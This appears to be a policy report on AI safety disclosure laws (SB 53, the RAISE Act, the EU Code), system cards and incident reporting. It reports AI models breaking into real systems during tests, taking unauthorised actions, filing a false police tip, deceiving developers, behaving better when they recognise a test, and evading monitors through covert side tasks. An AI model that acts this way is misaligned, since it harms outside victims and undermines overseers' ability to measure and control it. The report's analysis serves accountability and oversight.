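It is weaker evidence that published frameworks have that force. Deception is not one of the three tracked areas in the Preparedness Framework, so an outsider could not have predicted from those areas that the model would fail. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a poor product. The delay was short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). The evidence would be stronger if missing a published threshold led a developer to hold back a model that customers wanted.

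### What the laws require

Three sets of rules now turn parts of this voluntary system into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act uses much of the same wording. Governor Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, and an amended version became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

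| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| What developers publish | Safety framework; risk summary with each new model | The same, with the framework described "in detail" | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk; regulators get fuller versions |
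| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower protection | Special protection for some safety staff | None in the act itself | EU whistleblower law |
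| Who checks | State emergency office reviews incident reports; attorney general can sue | New state office reviews reports; attorney general can sue | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserve most of their duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at a tenth of that amount of computation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

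SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no threshold and prescribes no test, but it requires the developer to follow its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable as long as it stays in the framework. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Read literally, that lets a developer loosen a rule, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later.

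Both states' laws cover few incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm is reportable only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The only incident reportable without actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increase catastrophic risk.

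This definition in SB 53 did not cover the first prominent case, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called the omission a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm.

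The Code covers more types of incident. Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within 15. The theft of model weights can count as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The exemption is fair because an honest tester can get a difficult measurement wrong. Carmakers have similar protection if they use reasonable care.

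The size of the penalty is a bigger problem. For any developer large enough to face it, the $1 million maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The Assembly's amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million. New York also reduced its penalties from the original bill's maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

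The AI Act allows much larger fines. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million for breaking the rules. The same maximum applies to giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request, but a misleading blog post would not automatically be an offence.

SB 53 protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general or federal authorities if they reasonably believe the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send each person who uses it a monthly update. In court, once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

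Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections. The title overstates the problem, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53. The gap affects someone outside the safety team who sees a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law, such as an engineer who thinks the company's published threshold is far too high.

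The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York have to rely on other laws. In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act, including contractors and former employees. The Code also lists not retaliating against workers as one sign of a healthy safety culture.

### The first dispute over compliance

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet legal requirements, sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in every category. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers.

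OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had tested the models under its other document, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control. The four categories in the legal document match the risks named in the EU Code, which is probably why the two documents differ.

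The accusation looks fairly strong on the public record. If OpenAI did not assign the tiers, it apparently broke its own framework. If it assigned them internally, SB 53 required it to summarise the results when it released the models. OpenAI's best answer is probably that its other tests amount to the same assessment, but this is hard to argue for a category those tests did not cover. Only California's attorney general can bring the case. If a court found three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

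The dispute shows that outsiders can check specific written promises, since the Midas Project needed only public documents. It also shows why a company might avoid making them. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control, the Midas Project would have had little to accuse it of. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, or to keep their most demanding standards in a separate document. Vagueness was already a problem before the law took effect. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that its safeguards sections did not specify a level of assurance, so it was not "much of a commitment".

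### Can Washington override the states?

The White House has issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP. KPMG (2026) warned in August that some of these laws might face challenges under the order. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court or Congress to override it.

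In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, it would require twice-yearly audits of leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would replace unverified disclosure with something closer to what worked in Gujarat, depending on who chose the auditors and what those auditors could test.

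Both states can also designate a federal incident-reporting requirement at least as strict as their own, which developers can then follow instead. New York would still require a copy of each report.

States have continued to legislate, and Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

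### Do the laws create the conditions for candour?

| Condition | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable standard | Only if the developer writes one | Only if the developer writes one | Partly; the developer sets the acceptable level of risk |
| Data held by others | Little | Little | Regulators receive fuller reports |
| Real chance of retesting | No requirement | No requirement | Some |
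| Penalty for false statements | Small | Small | Potentially large |
| Protection for companies that report problems | Confidential reports | Confidential reports | Mostly confidential reports |
| Commercial gain from favourable claims | High | High | High |

Neither state law has the combination of safeguards that made reports more truthful in Gujarat. Developers can choose and pay any outside evaluator they use, and nobody has to repeat the evaluator's tests. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent of third-party involvement, but they can comply by reporting none. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions" rather than the verified compliance that is needed.

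The Code is better because developers of the riskiest models are generally expected to use qualified independent evaluators, and the AI Office can test a model itself. But developers can skip the outside evaluation if a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and find no suitable evaluator. They also usually choose the evaluators. How much the Code adds therefore depends on how often the AI Office uses its powers.

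The states' incident rules deserve more credit because they should encourage companies to report. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for failing to report an incident, but not for having one. The report is also exempt from public records requests, so a developer can file it without necessarily losing customers.

However, confidentiality also prevents outsiders from noticing that a report is missing or incomplete. San Francisco officials were able to notice this with Cruise. California's emergency office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The FDA's hidden database of device injuries showed how harmful withholding reports can be. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each incident report after a delay, with security details removed.

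### Arguments for starting with disclosure

Defenders of these laws argue, largely correctly, that AI has no settled tests against which a developer could certify a model. Nobody can measure a model's chance of helping to cause a pandemic to within a known error, as a laboratory can measure a drone's transmitting power. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* likewise argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave room to experiment.

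Early rules can also keep a poor measure in use, as California's did with disengagements for more than a decade. Computing thresholds could become just as outdated. Critics fear that a fixed threshold would eventually capture routine models while missing smaller, more efficient ones with dangerous capabilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them. New York's new office can write rules, which should help it respond faster, although it can't change the threshold in the statute.

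*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. The report defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, with developers designing their own risk management and public bodies verifying what they say. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the governor, first outlined this "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI.

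These arguments justify leaving the standard open for now, but not leaving developers' statements unchecked. An outsider can verify that a company ran the tests it described, used the released version of the model and reported the failures, even if nobody knows what score would be safe. The commissioned report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", but the law California enacted relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

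### Proposals for independent audits

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started only in 2030, to give what the California State Assembly called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, but the final law dropped it. AI auditors are scarce, and experts move quickly between the companies and the organizations that oversee them. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one participant has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

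But auditors are scarce partly because few firms will train staff for work that no one has to buy. A deadline for mandatory audits could help create the industry if it is realistic, unlike the EU's original deadline for certifying medical software.

Proposals for AI audits differ mainly in how much the auditor can see. In the least demanding, an auditor examines one system for a limited time. The most ambitious would give the auditor continuous access to confidential information and include checks that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Deep access increases the risk of leaks, since any outsider who can reach a model's weights could leak them.

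Who selects the auditor may matter as much as the auditor's access. Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its Risk Reports, which can be valuable, but a company that picks its reviewers can avoid harsh ones. The chemical industry's experience with compulsory outside certification is discouraging on this point.

A cheaper option would be to copy the backchecks from Gujarat. Each developer would pay into a common fund, and a public office would assign an evaluator at random to repeat, say, a fifth of the tests in a system card. The evaluator would need the exact model version, the test questions and the settings the developer used. If the developer reported that safeguards blocked 98% of dangerous requests and the evaluator found 80%, the office would ask why. The office would also need some secret questions, because a model can do well on familiar tests without being safer. Like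 Volkswagen's software, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if its developer never intended this.

New York has the beginnings of such a system. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers will share the cost of the new office but will not choose who oversees them. The office can also consider additional reporting and publication requirements. That power may not let it order developers to give outside testers access to unreleased models, but the office could start with released models, since anyone can usually buy access to those.

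## System cards and incident disclosures by AI developers

A system card is a developer's report on one model, released with it or soon afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI use their cards to report a model's abilities, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, how well the safeguards held up, and how the model behaved when it had a chance to deceive someone or break a rule. A card therefore combines two kinds of statement that carmakers keep separate: benchmark scores, which resemble declarations of conformity, and ratings such as "low risk", which are closer to the narrative in a voluntary vehicle safety report. Since July 2026 developers have also published a series of incident reports, which serve roughly the same purpose as crash reports.

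### One card taken apart

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Both names refer to the same model. Fable 5.1 is on general release, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users get direct access to it. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

| Claim in the card | Basis | Can an outsider check it? |
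|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 matches or beats Fable 5 on coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task | Benchmark scores | Largely, by buying access and rerunning the public benchmarks |
| Mythos 5.1 resists hidden malicious instructions better than earlier Claude models | Score on an external benchmark | Only with access to Mythos 5.1 |
| The model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Anthropic's internal logs | No |
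| The model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon | Tests and judgement, "with some uncertainty" | No |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Judgement | No |

A competitor or a customer can rerun a public coding benchmark and expose an error in the score Anthropic reported. But the claims that outsiders can check tend to be those that help sell the model. Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to check because they often require a version of the model without safeguards, and publishing a detailed weapons test would be reckless. These are good reasons for secrecy, but they mean that readers must rely most on the developer's word about the risks where a mistake would do the most damage.

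The 0.01% figure is hard to interpret without the number of completions Anthropic monitored. It would allow for up to 1,000 such events in 10 million completions and up to 100,000 in a billion. It also includes only the events that the monitoring caught.

A developer can also use its judgement to override a test score. In a test of how well it could run online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy to separate current models and used simulated targets instead of people. Both objections are reasonable, but a company can find faults in almost any test after an unwelcome result, and readers can't tell whether it would have examined a welcome result as closely.

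Still, the card contains a lot that a company interested only in formal compliance would have left out. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often. The model was also unusually good at completing covert side tasks without detection, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". OpenAI, by contrast, called GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" in its short safety overview and referred readers to the full card.

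Developers sometimes correct their cards after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a change log, dated two days after publication, that lists corrections to mislabelled figures and a wrongly described setting. OpenAI made a more substantial change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, adding that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI deserves credit for making and dating the correction, but anyone who read the card at launch missed an important caveat.

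### Late and missing cards

Several important models came out in 2025 without a card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, calling the release experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. Experts told TechCrunch that the card had too little detail for them to judge the model's safety. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card in August, about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no card at all, telling TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model".

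OpenAI had a fair point, because it already offered more capable reasoning models. But in these cases the developer itself decided whether a release was experimental or a model was on the frontier, and therefore whether it had to publish a system card yet. Cruise and Apple had similar freedom to decide which takeovers by test drivers to report.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a risk summary with each new frontier model. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI concerned what the system cards left out rather than a failure to publish them. Even a complete card can be out of date when it is published. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reported that the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. That same day, Anthropic staff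 identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. One of those models was Mythos 5, the less restricted form of Fable 5.

Anthropic could hardly have reassessed its models in a few hours, and it made the incidents public six days later. But a customer who read only the system card would have had an outdated view of the risk. Carmakers and device makers face the same problem when new evidence undermines an old certification, but they have recall systems to deal with it, and no such system exists for risk ratings.

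### Scoring transparency

Two groups publish scores that compare developers. In one set, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they disclose particular facts about their training data, computing power, model risks, or how people use their models. The average was about 40 points, compared with 58 in 2024, but the researchers had changed the indicators and the set of companies, so the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

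The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. In December 2025, the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and other companies, including xAI and Meta, grades in the D range.

Scores like these put some pressure on companies that publish little. But the transparency index, like the 17-point score for medical device summaries, measures only whether a company discloses something. IBM's score of 95 also comes largely from openness about things like training data, which is weak evidence of whether a developer would publish an alarming result. The institute's grades are more relevant to that question, but they depend more on the panel's views of good practice.

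### A reviewer with private access

Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case about misalignment into eight claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". The evaluation organisation METR reviewed that part of the report in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

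The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating, because two companies could both truthfully report low risk when only one has a reason that would still hold for later models. If a model is safe because it was trained well, its successor may well inherit some of that safety. If it is safe because it isn't capable of much harm, that reason weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic releases one every few months.

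METR's reviewers used Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report, so they could assess Anthropic's reasoning but not check the underlying data. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review. To its credit, it did neither, but readers can't know whether it would have allowed a harsher one.

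METR had much better access for its next project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave it unreleased models' benchmark scores, internal training metrics and time with researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic had written in its public August report that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

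Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the statement left out uncertainty that readers needed to know about. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk.

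This time Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, because helping competitors speed up could itself be dangerous, but the redaction also protects the company's commercial lead. The reviewers had seen a lot, unlike those who wrote the earlier, unredacted review, but the public got a heavily redacted version of their work.

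Reviewers with private access also find ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, which relied partly on a survey about how staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic's summary counted a missing response to one question as a negative. It also criticised the survey's framing and small sample. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

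Anthropic has volunteered some of its mistakes. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that its classifiers (filters meant to block dangerous requests) had an eleven-month gap related to chemical and biological weapons, and it revised an earlier risk rating (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). An outsider would have struggled to find that gap.

Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR some access. They joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All these reviews still depend on the developer's consent, whereas NHTSA did not need Zoox's consent to question it.

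### Who found the incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records, and it reported what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic began notifying the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July |
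| A fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | Public: 9 September |
| Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in British government tests | By early August 2026 | The UK AI Security Institute | Public: 4 August |
| An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal | June 2026 | Evidently not the government | Government: September |
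| A Claude model's false tip to a Philadelphia police site | July 2026 | Anthropic | Police: about two months later; public: October |

Anthropic published a week after it began its search, which is fast. The two victims it had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions, so the company could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. California's law probably did not require Anthropic to publish, although other laws may have required it to notify the victims. Few companies in the history of self-certification have disclosed something so damaging to themselves that was so unlikely to come out otherwise.

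OpenAI deserves similar credit for disclosing first. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might not have looked for incidents of its own, the earliest of which had already gone unnoticed for about six months.

The prospect of an outside reader also seems to have helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. Its first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts but left out a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts, which included the fourth incident, in August while assembling records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case "of similar or worse severity".

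The July report was quick but partly wrong. In it, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a configuration error had left internet access on and the models had written that they were in a simulation. By the end of August, Anthropic also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September it withdrew the milder explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model wrote.

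Anthropic had marked the July account as its current understanding, and it corrected the record within six weeks without a regulator forcing it to. It was less careful with Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked back the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. When a preliminary explanation favors a company, the company should not present it to lawmakers as a conclusion.

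The British case is different because an outsider held the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that were outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic couldn't have hidden this, so its October analysis, though useful, is weaker evidence of candour.

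The two sets of figures can't be compared directly. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%, while the British testers found unauthorised actions in 21% of theirs. Most of the runs Anthropic searched presumably had no working internet connection, the two counts covered different kinds of behaviour, and Anthropic's search was incomplete. Neither figure measures how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

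OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Disclosing these cases is better than not doing so, but as with Becton Dickinson's late reports, the count alone doesn't show how thoroughly OpenAI searched for such cases.

The Medicare breach is harder to excuse. It happened in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay would look worse if OpenAI knew in June than if it found the breach later in old logs. Either way, the government went about three months without a warning that could have helped it check its systems.

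In October Anthropic reported further incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. One model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Fortune reported. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

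This report came a month after Anthropic said its huge search had found nothing of similar or worse severity. Both statements can be true, since a false tip that nobody acted on is less severe than a break-in. But few readers in September would have guessed that a model had sent invented information to the police. A company's threshold for severity largely determines how many incidents the public hears about.

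### When a model recognises a test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. This problem has no close match in cars, drones or medical software. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected emissions tests, so somebody at the company knew about it. But a model can learn this behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and its developer may then publish a misleading result in good faith.

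Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share q of tests. The developer will then measure a rate of

(1 − q) × m.

If m is 1% and q is 90%, the developer measures 0.1%, a tenth of the rate that users would face if the model recognized every real situation as real. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong rate. An honest outside tester who repeated the tests would also get the wrong rate, so the backchecks that worked in Gujarat would not catch this error.

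Developers try to estimate q by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI, for example, looks for passages in which a model considers how someone will grade or reward it. But models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so that reasoning is a less reliable guide. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

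There is some direct evidence that a model's answers can depend on who will see them. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its break-in, the model admitted possible harm more readily after being told that no outside observer would see its answers.

In the break-ins, Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake, repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. Anthropic found that the model's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that clearer signs of reality did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers who study only how models behave when they recognise a test could miss a model that treats real systems as part of one.

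Anthropic later recreated parts of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the recreation. The experiment therefore can't show how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation.

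Ordinary use avoids some of these problems because the situations are real. METR's confidence in an earlier Anthropic assessment rested partly on weeks of public use without major incidents, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). This evidence is useful but depends on someone noticing when things go wrong. The victims Anthropic first contacted in July had noticed nothing, and the January break-in went undiscovered until August. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, though, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

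### Changes to system cards

The easiest improvement would be to start each system card with a table of the claims behind the release decision. For each claim, the developer would state who ran the test, on which version of the model and how many times, and whether an outsider could repeat it. The developer should also set in advance what result would cross a threshold and what would make the test invalid, so that it can't dismiss an unwelcome score afterwards. American vehicle standards work largely because they come with a test procedure. California's disengagement reports failed partly because companies could decide afterwards what counted.

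AI developers should report the denominator with each percentage, as Waymo does in its crash data. Readers could then turn "fewer than 0.01%" into a maximum number of events and compare it with the figure in the next system card.

If outside evaluators repeat some of the developer's tests, in backchecks modelled on Gujarat's, the system card should show both sets of results side by side. If a test is too dangerous to publish, the evaluators could repeat it confidentially and publish only whether their results matched the developer's.

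Developers should also say which conclusions depend on withheld evidence. METR already negotiates the right to disclose this, and system cards could include a similar statement. An outside reviewer could confirm that the statement omits nothing important, and should be free to publish its confirmation or refusal without the developer's approval. Tesla's redacted crash narratives show how little outsiders can check without such a statement.

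Each system card should link to an incident log with four dates for every entry: when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it, when it told those affected and when it told the public. Missing dates made it impossible to tell whether hundreds of thousands of medical device reports were late. With all four dates, readers could distinguish a company that is poor at finding incidents from one that finds them but delays disclosing them. The log should include minor incidents, at least as counts by type. After a serious incident, the developer should review any risk rating the incident calls into question and date the review.

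The older industries offer less guidance on how to handle models that recognise tests. A developer could report how often a model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, and give the results with and without those runs. This would miss cases where the model detected a possible test but its output didn't mention it, so the system card should also compare test results with the same behaviour in monitored real use, and be updated a few months after release. The FDA planned similar follow-up reports in its precertification scheme.
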